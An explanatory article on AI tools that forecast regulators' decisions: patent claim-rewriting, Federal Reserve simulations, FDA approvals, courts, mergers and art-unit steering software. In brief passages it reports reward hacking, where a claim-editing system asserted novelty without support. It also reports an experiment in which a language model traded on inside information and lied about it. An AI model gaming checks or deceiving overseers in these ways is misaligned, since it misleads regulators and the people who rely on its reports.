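# Can firms' AI systems predict and pre-empt regulators?

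## What does it mean for an AI system to anticipate a regulator?

A regulator here is a public body that makes rules, grants approvals, inspects or punishes in some area of business, such as a patent office, a drug agency, or a central bank when it supervises other banks. Anticipating a regulator means predicting what it will do and using that prediction to decide how to act. Firms have long done this, often by paying lawyers and former officials for their judgement. They now use AI systems for the same work, and some of these systems can act on their predictions as well as report them.

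Patents offer a small example. A patent application contains claims, sentences that define what the inventor would own, and a patent office examiner rejects a claim if earlier publications already disclose it. In *ToC*, Yu, Liang and Hu (2025) gave two roles to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse text. The model acted as an examiner, checking each element of a claim against earlier publications, and as an editor, rewriting the elements that failed so that the examiner could check them again. In their worked example, the claim first described a processor that receives an image and applies a filter to it. The claim passed after the editor added "adaptive contrast enhancement", replaced the filter with the broader "process the image", and finally restricted the enhancement to greyscale images.

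A firm that used such a system would draft its filing, predict the agency's answer and rewrite the filing until the predicted answer improved. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the real answer would improve too. They worked from old US cases, and no patent office ruled on the rewritten claims.

The idea of law as prediction is much older than AI. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law*, defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences and sees little difference between a fine and a tax. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) applied this view to profit-maximising firms that build robots.

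### The four-step loop

To anticipate a regulator with AI, a firm gathers the regulator's past decisions, predicts the next one, chooses the most profitable conduct given that prediction, and learns from the result, which it adds to the record of past decisions.

Gathering data starts with whatever the agency publishes. Yu and colleagues drew 1,145 cases from a US Patent and Trademark Office research dataset, and examiners had rejected all but 106 of them. A firm that has dealt with an agency for years can also search its own correspondence with the agency, which a newcomer doesn't have. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, uses AI to look for the questions that regulators keep asking about its submissions, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Can AI predict the regulatory future*.

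The prediction may be a single list of expected objections. Peer AI, a San Francisco start-up, sells drug companies software that forecasts a regulator's queries from its responses to earlier applications, taking into account the therapeutic area, the type of submission and the review committee. Because officials differ, the prediction may instead be a range of possible answers. *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 real appeal cases on 14 simulated examiners with different temperaments. In a comparison run, examiners with neutral settings reached a favourable decision (a grant or an invitation to amend) 41.6% of the time, and increasing strictness alone cut this to 8.0%. The direction of that effect proves little, because the strict examiners were told to reject when in doubt. But earlier research cited in the paper found that grant rates differ widely between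 real examiners, so a firm that knows who will read its application should be able to forecast better than one that knows only the office.

The choice of conduct is a calculation of expected value. Write $p(d \mid a)$ for the predicted probability that the regulator takes decision $d$ if the firm does $a$, and $v(a,d)$ for what the firm then gains or loses. The firm picks the $a$ with the largest value of

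$$\sum_d p(d \mid a)\, v(a,d).$$

A better forecast can change which patent claim a firm files even when the invention and the law stay the same. Suppose a broad claim would be worth $10 million and has a 30% chance of success, while a narrow one would be worth $6 million and has an 80% chance. The narrow claim has the higher expected value, $4.8 million against $3 million. If a better forecast puts the broad claim's chance with this particular examiner at 60%, its expected value rises to $6 million and the firm files that one instead. The same calculation applies to penalties. Conduct that earns $5 million and carries a 10% chance of a $20 million fine has an expected gain of $3 million, so a firm that considers only the expected payoff would go ahead.

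Firms learn fastest from regulators that respond often. A patent examiner's written report, called an office action, is usually part of an exchange in which the applicant replies and the examiner responds. *PatRe* (2026) turned 480 recent examination records into a test in which language models write both the examiner's and the applicant's parts. A firm's staff can draw lessons from a regulator's responses themselves, or the firm can automate the learning with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it try actions and adjusting it towards those that score higher.

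Much then depends on how the system is scored. Real rulings are slow and costly to collect, so a developer will be tempted to use a simulated regulator. The system then learns what scores well in the simulation, which may not satisfy the real regulator. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measured goal in a way its designer did not intend. Something close to it happened in the patent example, where Yu and colleagues sorted their system's errors and counted 113 revisions, about one in ten, that claimed novelty without support.

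Regulators learn too. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation study, treats the interaction between regulators and firms as a feedback loop. The regulator formalises a rule, firms learn its limits, the regulator detects what they are doing and responds, and the firms start searching again. In such a loop, old decisions become less reliable as evidence, possibly because of the firms' own behaviour.

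### Which decisions leave a record

A firm may want to predict a ruling on its application, a penalty, the choice of whom to inspect, a new rule or an emergency intervention. The public record is much fuller for some of these than for others.

Rulings on applications leave the most written records. The US patent office received 475,223 applications in 2025, according to *PatRe*, and its examiners give written reasons when they reject one. Jang and colleagues drew their cases from a collection of 18,049 appeal decisions from 2009 to 2024. These cases are self-selected, because applicants who accept a rejection or win approval at once don't appeal.

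Drug approvals have a shorter public record. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. The agency historically did not release these letters while an application was pending, and FDA researchers found in 2015 that firms announcing a rejection left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that developers had been "playing a guessing game". *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes an expert who regards failed applications as a source of knowledge.

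That first batch covered only drugs that the agency later approved, so a model trained on it would have examples of problems that companies fixed but none of problems that kept a drug from being approved. The agency has also released letters irregularly. It published 89 more in September 2025, stopped in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the practice, and posted 14 more in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026).

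A firm can estimate the size of a penalty more confidently than its likelihood. Many regulators publish their fines and settlements, often with the facts of the case, partly to deter others. They say much less about the violations they noticed and let go with a warning, and nothing about those they missed.

Inspections have a similar gap. Agencies often disclose where inspectors went and what they found, but seldom the full scoring they used to rank the sites they did not inspect. Software may produce that ranking. Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, reports agency leaders as saying that the FDA now uses AI in planning inspections.

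An AI system predicting new rules has plenty of text to work with. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Before that, officials give speeches and testify. RAPS's *From Reactive to Predictive*, a workshop from a professional society for regulatory staff, teaches people to use AI on such material to spot policy shifts earlier. But each rule is close to a one-off, so there are few comparable cases, and a rule can depend on who holds office. Makary asked Congress in April 2026 for explicit power to release information from the rejection letters, and resigned the following month.

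Emergency interventions, such as the rescue of a failing bank, provide the least data to learn from. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) explains that financial crises are infrequent and each is unlike the last, which makes machine learning difficult. To predict a rescue, a firm has to reason from the authorities' aims and powers, with few past cases to check its reasoning against.

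### Planning, gaming, evasion and capture

Honest and dishonest firms can both use a good forecast of what a regulator will do. In compliance planning, a firm uses the forecast to meet a requirement properly the first time. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) suggests that drug companies simulate how an FDA algorithm might read a submission, then fix any gaps and ambiguities before filing. The agency gets a clearer application, and the practice doesn't appear to harm anyone.

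Gaming is conduct that satisfies the letter of a rule or test while defeating its purpose. Suppose a safety duty applies to companies with 100 or more employees, and a company of 198 splits itself into two companies of 99. The split breaks no rule, but the workers lose the protection. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), two economists who study financial stability, warn that AI lets private firms "optimise against existing regulatory frameworks". *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* looks for firms clustering closer to the legal boundary, a symptom of gaming that an outsider could measure.

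Evasion means breaking a rule and avoiding detection. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics recounts an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model, told to comply with securities laws, traded on inside information and lied about it. The experiment was controlled and involved no real market or victim.

A regulator is captured when it regularly serves the interests of the firms it regulates at the public's expense. The standard historical example is the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to restrain the railways and which critics later accused of protecting them from competition by lorries. Firms can capture a regulator without forecasting software, though knowing in advance which arguments persuade an official would presumably help.

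Some real cases will be hard to classify, such as the image-processing claim. If the inventor had built the contrast enhancement, writing it into the claim is ordinary planning, since patent applicants are supposed to say what is new. If the software made the feature up because the simulated examiner could not find it in earlier publications, the claim passes the test without describing a real invention. The editor's instructions favoured passing the test: "Prefer minimal change that defeats the cited evidence." Someone who saw only the finished claim could not tell which had happened.

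### Who acts on the forecast

In the drug industry, software lists the questions a regulator is likely to ask, and an employee usually still decides which ones deserve an answer before the company files. Panellists at a Barcelona conference in November 2026, which RAPS covered in *Regulatory intelligence requires critical thinking*, thought that AI could gather and process regulatory information in bulk but that professionals were still needed to interpret it. The strict form of this arrangement is called a "human in the loop". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one in which people review and approve actions before the system executes them.

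An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as filing documents or placing trades. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically build one by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and adding software that lets it plan. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, defines an agent by its "delegated authority" and adds that the term describes a role. On that view, the same model is a forecasting tool when it advises a compliance officer and an agent when the firm lets it file documents.

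Many of the systems firms build will probably have people review some cases but not others. The patent system flags a case for human review only when the simulated examiner's uncertainty passes a threshold. Ibrahim Kamstrup-Akkaoui, a vice president at Novo Nordisk, told Pharmaceutical Technology that people should intervene where the AI's outcome is most uncertain, and that he expects agents to handle the "full flow" of the company's processes within a couple of years. This is a sensible way to ration expert attention, but nobody reviews the confident forecasts, which are the ones most worth acting on.

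Delegation can also leave less evidence of a forecast. An employee who makes a filing based on a forecast has presumably read it, and may have kept a copy. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may act as if it had predicted regulators without ever stating what they will do, because training can push it towards conduct that they leave alone. Brunnermeier describes a one-sided version of this, in which agents learn how people think and respond but people cannot reliably anticipate the agents. He presents it as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance likely outweigh the risks.

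## How accurately can AI predict what regulators will decide?

Researchers have tested AI forecasts of interest rates, drug approvals, court rulings and mergers, and the accuracy ranges from near-perfect to no better than a coin toss. Much of that range comes from differences in how they ran the tests. If a test uses past decisions, the language model's training data may include the outcomes, a flaw known as data leakage. High accuracy can also mean little when one outcome is much more common than the others. If an agency approves 85% of the applications it decides, someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 85% of the time. A forecast has to beat this base rate to be useful to a firm.

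### Simulating the Federal Reserve

The most detailed tests concern the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate for the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. Its decisions are monetary policy, not regulation, because it doesn't rule on any firm's conduct. It suits researchers because it votes eight times a year on a fixed timetable and publishes the result. It is probably also easier to predict than most regulators, because central bankers work hard to tell markets what to expect.

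*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the committee with five AI agents, all running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The system starts with figures on inflation, unemployment, growth and past rate changes, as they stood two days before the meeting. It also uses the Beige Book, a Federal Reserve report on business conditions in each region, and the "dot plot", a chart on which each policymaker marks where interest rates ought to go. An analyst agent then uses the prices of interest-rate futures, contracts whose value depends on the coming decision, to estimate how likely investors think a rise or a cut is. An economist agent drafts three options, typically one favouring lower rates, one neutral and one favouring higher rates.

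Three member agents study this material, argue about the options and vote. To give the agents characters, Hou and colleagues grouped real past members by features such as region, party, years of service and how strongly each person's language favoured higher rates. They named the three resulting types Regional Pragmatists, Academic Balancers and Central Policymakers.

The test covered all 16 scheduled meetings from February 2023 to December 2024, and the system simulated each one five times. The basic version got 14 right. Hou and colleagues then let the agents practise on earlier meetings and showed them the real decision after each one, but the score stayed at 14. In the best version, the agents reasoned in drafts of no more than 30 words a step and then revised them. It got 15 right (93.75%). The reported errors imply that its one wrong prediction was in the right direction but off by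 a quarter of a percentage point.

The committee left rates alone at nine of those 16 meetings, so always guessing "hold" would have been right 56.25% of the time. On direction alone (rise, hold or cut), the best version was right every time. A random forest, an older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, was right at 10 meetings. A simple linear regression was right at only five, fewer than always guessing "hold", so it is a weak baseline.

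The futures market would have been a harder benchmark to beat. FedSight's agents use the market's odds as part of their evidence, but Hou and colleagues don't report how often those odds alone predicted the right decision. Investors have usually settled on an answer two days before a meeting, so the agents may have done little more than repeat it. The sample is also small, and a system that gets 15 out of 16 right could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

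FedSight followed an earlier simulation, *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024). *MiniFed* modelled named participants from 2018, using their careers and past speeches, and took them through five stages: an economist's proposals, private reflection, opening statements, debate, and a vote after a legal review. The simulated committee matched the real one's decision at six of that year's eight meetings. Predicting the same outcome every time would have matched four, because four meetings ended in a rate rise and four in a hold. The simulated individuals were less accurate than the committee as a whole, and one voted the same way as the real person at only three meetings.

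Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) set a much harder test in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*. They chose 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 at which the committee's decision differed from both the one before and the one after, so predicting a repeat of the previous decision would always be wrong. The agents had to predict each decision two weeks ahead from the Beige Book, recent unemployment and inflation figures, and the last two rate decisions, without market prices.

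Seven agents took part, ranging from "strong hawkish" (inclined to raise rates to fight inflation) to "strong dovish" (inclined to cut them to help the economy). Each made a prediction, read the others' predictions and reasons, and could then revise its own, for up to ten rounds. The group predicted 31 meetings correctly, compared with 30 for always guessing "hold".

That comparison slightly understates the model's skill, because always guessing "hold" never identifies a change. Takano and colleagues used an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over the three outcomes. Their system scored 0.476, against about 0.22 for always guessing "hold". It never predicted a rise when the committee cut, or a cut when the committee raised. The debate helped, since a simple vote without it scored 0.415. Still, the agents correctly predicted only seven of the 15 rises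 and four of the 15 cuts, and they were wrong at nearly half the meetings.

| Simulation | Meetings | Correct | Correct if always guessing the commonest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, best version | 16 (2023–2024) | 15 | 9 |
| Hou and colleagues, best version | 8 (2018) | 8 | 4 |
| Seok and colleagues | 8 (2018) | 6 | 4 |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 turning points (2000–2025) | 31 | 30 |

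All three teams had agents debate and vote, so that design can't explain much of the gap between 94% and 52%. The differences in the tests look more important. The 94% came from predicting ordinary meetings two days ahead with market odds available, while the 52% came from predicting turning points two weeks ahead without market odds. FedSight also ran on a larger model.

### Had the model already read the answer?

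FedSight's perfect score on the 2018 meetings is the least informative figure in the table, because GPT-4o's training data runs well past 2018 and almost certainly includes news reports of all eight decisions. The later test has the same problem in part, because six of its 16 meetings took place before October 2023, which OpenAI originally gave as the end of GPT-4o's training data.

Hou and colleagues accept that leakage is a concern but argue that it didn't drive their result, because their agents reason from documents of the time and did better than models that relied on training alone. This may be right, but they did not test it. In MiniFed, the forecasters had a different unfair advantage. Seok and colleagues gave their agents the first part of the Tealbook, an internal economic briefing that the Federal Reserve releases only after five years, though they held back the second part, which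 lists the policy options. No firm could have made those forecasts in 2018, because none would have had the briefing.

Leakage does not always produce a high score. Takano and colleagues told GPT-4o mini the month of each of their 60 meetings, and the model had probably read about most of them, but it still predicted only half of the outcomes correctly. Nobody can tell from a score how much of it came from memory.

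A common precaution is to tell the model to ignore information from after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether this works in *Fake Date Tests*. They gave a model a set of economic figures, such as an interest rate of 3%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asked it to predict the Federal Reserve's rate a year later. One version gave the true date, May 2005, and the other gave a made-up one, February 2030. Both told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 apart from those figures. A model that followed this instruction should give much the same answer to both, because it would use no other information about either year.

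Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 quarterly dates, with 100 forecasts for each version, and also asked about inflation and growth. All three models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed. A model might react to a date for reasons unrelated to memory, so they also compared a range of later dates with one another, and mostly found smaller differences. An instruction to forget therefore looks like a poor safeguard.

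It is safer to test a model on events that happened after its training ended. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) used language-model agents to study how European Central Bank press conferences move markets, then repeated the analysis using only conferences from January 2025 to March 2026, which all came after the model's training data. The paper concerns market volatility, not the bank's decisions, but anyone could test FedSight's design the same way on the Fed's 2025 and 2026 meetings.

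### Drug approvals and the 85% problem

An even safer method is to make the forecast before anyone knows the answer. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, built a system that does this every day, using the news to write questions about events that will be settled the next day. On the multiple-choice questions, 23 combinations of forecasting software and language model all scored between 69.5% and 73.8%. Chen and colleagues' system stood out more for the quality of its probabilities than for its number of right answers. It also led FutureX, a public forecasting contest with weekly questions, for three weeks in a row.

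One of their worked examples is the FDA's decision on zilurgisertib, a drug for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a very rare disease in which soft tissue turns to bone. The FDA had to decide by Saturday 26 September 2026. In the main trial, one of 32 treated patients developed new bone growths, as did five of 31 in the comparison group. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the trial missed its main goal. On a secondary measure, though, the drug cut the volume of new bone by more than 99%.

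Two days before the deadline, the system started from about 85%, the share of drugs the FDA had approved on decision day so far in 2026. It lowered this sharply because of the failed trial goal and because Mirum Pharmaceuticals, the company selling the drug, had warned investors of a possible rejection. It then raised the figure partway back because the disease is severe and the FDA had approved an earlier drug for it based on the same volume measure. Its final forecast was a 57% chance of approval, 39% of a rejection letter and 4% of a delay.

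The system also had to predict what would be public by 10.30 on Friday night. In six earlier approvals with a weekend deadline, the company had always announced the decision by the Friday. Companies had announced only two of six rejections that quickly. The system estimated a 57% chance of approval and a 90% chance that the companies would announce an approval in time, which made the chance of a public approval by the cutoff about 51%. It put the chance of no announcement at 30%, and treated silence as probably a sign of bad news. The FDA approved the drug, and the companies announced it at seven o'clock that Friday evening.

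The system predicted the right outcome, but anyone who knew only the base rate would have done the same with more confidence. A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 0 as a perfect result. Because the drug was approved, the system's forecast of 57% scores 0.43², or about 0.18, while the base rate of 85% scores 0.15², or about 0.02. On this one drug, the system's research made its forecast worse than the base rate alone.

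The research may still have been useful. Suppose the FDA approves 57% of drugs with evidence as mixed as this. Over many such drugs, forecasts of 57% would score about 0.25 on average and forecasts of 85% about 0.32. Lower is better, so the careful forecaster would do better. A single case can't show which forecaster is better, and Chen and colleagues present zilurgisertib as an illustration. A proper test would need dozens of drugs with a real chance of rejection.

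Overall accuracy can also understate how useful a model is. Suppose the FDA approves 85 of 100 applications, and a model predicts ten rejections and is right about six of them. The model is 87% accurate, only two points better than always guessing "approved". But it identifies six of the 15 rejections in advance, while always guessing "approved" would miss them all. A drug company or its investors might pay a good deal for those predictions.

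Earlier work on drugs avoided this problem by measuring how well a model ranks them. *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2019) used data on past drugs and trials to predict which drugs would reach the market. Its model ranked a drug that won approval above one that didn't 78% of the time for drugs that had been through mid-stage trials and 81% of the time for those that had been through late-stage trials, compared with 50% by chance. Much of what it predicted was whether a drug would work and whether its maker would keep pursuing it, both of which came before the FDA's decision.

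A language model that forecasts FDA decisions also has to read the agency's documents correctly. In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA reviewers on a test about drug labels, the official documents that describe each medicine. Even when given the whole label, the best model answered only 56% of the factual questions correctly.

### Courts

Researchers have been predicting court decisions for longer than regulators' decisions, but some of the best-known accuracy figures should be read with caution. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reviews two of them. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83% of individual US Supreme Court justices' votes without using the content of the cases. But their method predicted each justice's vote from the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which no litigant has in advance. Medvedeva and colleagues predicted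 violations of the European Convention on Human Rights with 75% accuracy from the text of the European Court's judgments. The court writes its judgments after it knows the result, so its account of the facts may favour that result.

Language models have not obviously done better on hard cases. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models which side should win in cases on which the judges had disagreed. GPT-4o matched the court 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models agreed with one another more often than with the court, possibly because they had trained on similar texts. If the same is true of forecasts about regulators, firms that buy them from different suppliers may make the same mistakes.

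Memorisation of past cases seems to inflate AI models' scores in this field less than one might fear. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could match a legal point to the right precedent, which a lawyer has to do before predicting a ruling. The strongest models could often pick out what a court had held from the citation alone, so they had plainly memorised some case law. But hiding the names and citations lowered the models' scores on the matching task by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

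### Mergers, enforcement, tax and inspections

In March 2025, *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis* called the use of large language models to predict merger outcomes "an unexplored frontier". *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) now provides a good test. Its system predicted the outcomes of 404 large deals across 42 countries, announced between February and December 2025. Twelve research agents each study one aspect of a deal, such as its financing, its shareholders or the risk that a competition authority will object. A version of GPT-4o, which the team trained further on earlier deals, then turns their findings into probabilities.

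The team guarded against leakage more carefully than most. They used only models whose training data ended before the first test deal. They also kept the system off the open web and news feeds, because publishers edit old pages and search engines can let later information through. The agents worked from company filings and other documents with reliable dates.

About 84% of the deals closed as announced, so a forecaster could have been 84% accurate by always predicting success. Jajal and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that gives good and bad outcomes equal weight, and on which lower scores are better. Always predicting a 50% chance of success would score 0.25, and always predicting certain success would score 0.5. Their system scored 0.151. Probabilities from share prices scored 0.199 after a statistical correction, and standard language models given the same research scored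 between 0.201 and 0.259. This is stronger evidence than the Federal Reserve simulations offer, because the system beat the share-price probabilities on deals that it could not have read about.

But it is evidence about deals, which can also fail because shareholders vote them down, a lender withdraws or a better offer arrives. Jajal and colleagues didn't separately score the system's predictions of whether a competition authority would block or clear a merger. One of their side experiments suggests that forecasting regulators contributed only modestly to its accuracy. With just the basic facts of each deal, the system scored 0.172. Adding research on regulatory risk improved this to 0.167, while adding research on who owned the shares improved it to 0.158.

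The closest test for securities enforcement examined whether AI could identify companies that insiders might trade in, not whether it could predict whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would pursue. The SEC has sued a man who learned that his own drug company was about to be bought and then traded in a similar company, a practice known as shadow trading. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) used a model to look for such similar companies by comparing their official filings. Across 30 takeovers, the similarity of the filings had almost no correlation (0.07) with how the other companies' shares moved on the day the takeover was announced.

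Published tests that forecast tax rulings or the SEC's choice of targets are hard to find. The lack of tests on tax rulings is surprising, because tax authorities issue many written rulings and some countries publish them with the names removed. Inspections are harder to study from outside. Much of the research on them has aimed to help agencies find the worst offenders, and a model that finds offenders predicts inspections only if the agency chooses whom to inspect in the same way. Some firms may have private forecasts of all these decisions, but outsiders can't judge them without published scores.

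### Which decisions a firm can forecast

AI has produced good predictions for decisions that officials make often, explain in writing and approach in much the same way each time. Interest-rate votes and rulings on patents and routine drug applications fit this description. Bank stress tests, in which a regulator calculates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, may also fit it where the regulator publishes its methods. A firm can calculate how often each outcome has occurred in past decisions of these kinds and check its forecasts against real outcomes within months.

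The timing of a forecast matters as much as its accuracy. FedSight made its predictions two days before each meeting, and the zilurgisertib forecast came two days before the FDA's deadline. That is early enough for a trader, but a drug company needs a forecast years earlier, when it is designing its trial and can still choose a different main goal. None of these tests measured how well AI can predict a regulator that far ahead. Takano and colleagues forecast two weeks ahead and scored lower than FedSight, a hint that accuracy drops quickly as forecasts are made earlier.

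Rare decisions by closed groups are much harder to predict. Chen and colleagues published forecasts of the 2026 Nobel Prizes before the announcements. A Nobel committee is a small panel that meets in private and makes a one-off choice, though it isn't a regulator. For the physics and peace prizes, no AI system did better than a forecaster who named nobody, and neither did the prediction market Kalshi in physics. Chen and colleagues' system was the only one to list the physics winner, Francis Halzen, but it did so in just one of three attempts and gave him an average probability of 1%. A firm trying to predict a landmark antitrust case or a rescue in a financial crisis also has few comparable cases.

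Even a good record of past decisions can be a poor guide when the decision-makers change. Hou and colleagues warn that their results may not hold after a significant change of political regime, and the Federal Reserve had only one chair during their test period. A patent applicant assigned to a newly hired examiner has no past decisions by that examiner to study. In the drug forecast, the 85% approval rate came from 2026 alone, the year Makary resigned as commissioner, and the case for approval rested partly on the agency's current principles for judging evidence on rare diseases. New leaders could withdraw those principles in a day, and a model that relied on old decisions would keep producing confident probabilities until enough new rulings showed they were wrong.

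## How do firms already use such predictions?

Several companies sell software that predicts which examiner the US patent office will assign to an application, and patent attorneys use the predictions to reword applications before filing them. This is the clearest commercial example of firms using AI to anticipate a regulator, because the vendors advertise the software for this purpose.

The patent office divides its examiners into about 500 teams called art units, each covering a field of technology, and organizes the units into larger groups. Patent Bots, a vendor, contrasts two of these units on its sales page, *Where would you rather be?*. Art unit 3689 grants 5% of applications, while art unit 2652 grants 79%. The company says a software or machine-learning invention could go either to a business-methods unit like the first or to a computing unit like the second.

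Some of this gap comes from a change in the law. In *Alice* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a patent on an automated way of reducing risk in financial transactions because it covered an abstract idea. Examiners in finance and business methods then began rejecting far more applications. Mehrle reports in *Forum Shopping Within the United States Patent and Trademark Office* that grants fell from 25% of formal actions to about 2.6% in the group that handles finance, banking and insurance, but changed little in many other units. An attorney whose client has invented payment software therefore has good reason to describe it as data processing and play down the business side.

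### How the software steers an application

Patent Bots trained a neural network on public patent records to learn how the patent office assigns applications. When an attorney gives it a draft, the network lists the three likeliest groups and the five likeliest art units (teams of examiners), along with the words in the claims that it associates with each prediction. The attorney can change those words and rerun the prediction until a preferred unit ranks first. In May 2026, the company added a summary of the prediction to the proofreading tools in its Microsoft Word add-in because the step was easy to overlook (Patent Bots, 2026).

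Rival products give attorneys similar information. PatSnap's *How Do I Use The Art Unit Predictor Report?* describes a tool that takes a passage from a draft and returns three likely art units, with the share of applications each one allows and the names of its examiners. LexisNexis sells estimates of how likely an application is to be assigned to a particular type of examiner. The predictions can also affect which inventions a company tries hardest to protect. The law firm Fredrikson suggests filing "more aggressively" for inventions that will probably go to favourable groups, and more passively for the rest.

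The sales argument comes down to a short sum. Write $P(u \mid t)$ for the probability that an application with text $t$ goes to art unit $u$, and $g_u(x)$ for the chance that this unit grants a patent on invention $x$. The overall chance of a patent is then

$$\sum_u P(u \mid t)\, g_u(x).$$

Suppose a draft has a 60% chance of going to unit 3689 and a 40% chance of going to unit 2652. At the advertised grant rates, the overall chance of a patent is about 35%. If new wording changes those chances to 20% and 80%, the overall chance of a patent rises to about 64%, although the invention is the same.

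The weak point is $g_u(x)$, because the advertised rates are averages over all the applications a unit receives, and unit 3689 may receive weaker ones. If so, a strong application would have a better than 5% chance there and would gain less by moving than the advertised rates suggest. Mehrle tries to address this by comparing units with similar subjects. In 2016, unit 3628 was five times as likely as unit 3689 to grant a patent, though the office described both as covering business processing, pricing and reservations. That is a fairer comparison, but units with the same official description can still receive applications of different quality.

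### Does steering work?

The sales page quotes an attorney at the law firm Harrity who credits the tool with helping to "reframe many patent applications to land in more favorable art units". This is decent evidence that law firms use the software, but it doesn't show how the applications would have done without the tool.

Patent Bots' *How accurate is our Art Unit Predictor?* (2020) reports the company's own test of the tool on 10,000 applications it had not trained on. The tool's first choice of art unit was right for 48% of them, and the right unit was among its top five for 80%. With 504 units, that is far better than chance. But the test measured only how well the tool predicted where an application would go as written. Steering works only if the new wording also changes the assignment and the new unit is more likely to grant that particular application.

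The office changed its procedure soon after that test. Since October 2020, an automated system has assigned new applications. According to the office's manual, as quoted by BlueIron IP, applications go "directly to individual examiners" based on their classification codes. *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024) cites research by Pairolero and de Grazia, who found that the system matched applications more closely to examiners' earlier work and effectively ended the previously roughly random assignment.

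Automation may have made steering easier. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s Increased Automation of Patent Assignments* (2022) argues that a machine is easier to predict than a person because it gives the same answer every time, and that outsiders might eventually predict the individual examiner almost perfectly. As evidence, it includes a graph of Patent Bots' tool becoming more accurate over two years in which only its data changed. One reader objected that the graph had no error bars, so the rise could be noise. Other commenters said that examiners now review an application's classification and can challenge it, which could make steering harder by giving the office a chance to catch a misleading draft.

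No independent study appears to have measured whether these tools help applicants win more patents. The closest is *Parsing the Impact of Alice and the PEG* (Chien, Halkowski and colleagues, 2020), which had no data on who used the tools and so looked for an indirect effect. If large companies were steering their applications away from the units that *Alice* had hit hardest, and small applicants could not afford to, small applicants' share of the filings in those units should have grown. It stayed roughly steady for applications filed from 2010 to 2018. That could be because few companies were steering, because small applicants were doing it too, or because steering didn't work. The study also covers only older tools, since Patent Bots did not launch its predictor until 2020.

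There is better evidence that firms seek out lenient examiners by other means. Applicants have to disclose the earlier patents they know of, but they can send part of the list before the office picks an examiner and the rest afterwards. *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?* (Barber and Diestre, 2022) studied 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006, when the citations in the first part could influence which examiner the office picked. Firms with the most to gain tended to put patents handled by lenient examiners in the first part and leave those handled by tough examiners for later. They did this without AI, so prediction software probably meets a demand that already existed.

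### Tax, medicines and new rules

Tax advisers have had similar software for years. Blue J, a Toronto company, built its early business on predicting how courts would decide tax disputes. An adviser answers questions about a client's situation, such as how much control a business has over a worker, and the software estimates the chance that a court would treat the worker as an employee. The adviser can then change an answer and see how the estimate changes. A client might use the result to reorganise the work, settle with the tax authority or drop a weak argument. The software only advises, and it predicts the court's decision, not whether the tax authority will bring a case.

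Drug companies' tools for rehearsing reviewers' questions, such as Peer AI's software and Novo Nordisk's searches of its old correspondence, also only advise.

Compliance and lobbying teams buy forecasts of new rules, often under the name "horizon scanning". Much of this software collects proposed rules, speeches and consultation papers and flags the ones that matter to a particular business, which is closer to sorting than to forecasting. Some vendors also sell probabilities. FiscalNote, a Washington-based company, has offered estimates of whether a bill will pass, although legislatures decide on bills, not regulators. A compliance team may use a forecast to prepare early, and a lobbying team may use it to try to change the result.

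Patent software also leaves the last step to a person, the attorney, who rewrites and files the claims. LexisNexis says patent strategy will "likely never be a completely automated activity" because it depends on factors such as the client's finances and appetite for risk. LexisNexis sells software to attorneys, so it has a commercial reason to say this. The law firm Goodwin (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents for the applicant and the examiner could one day negotiate claims with little human involvement. For now, the patent office's own system, which assigns examiners, acts with the least supervision.

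### The case for better forecasts

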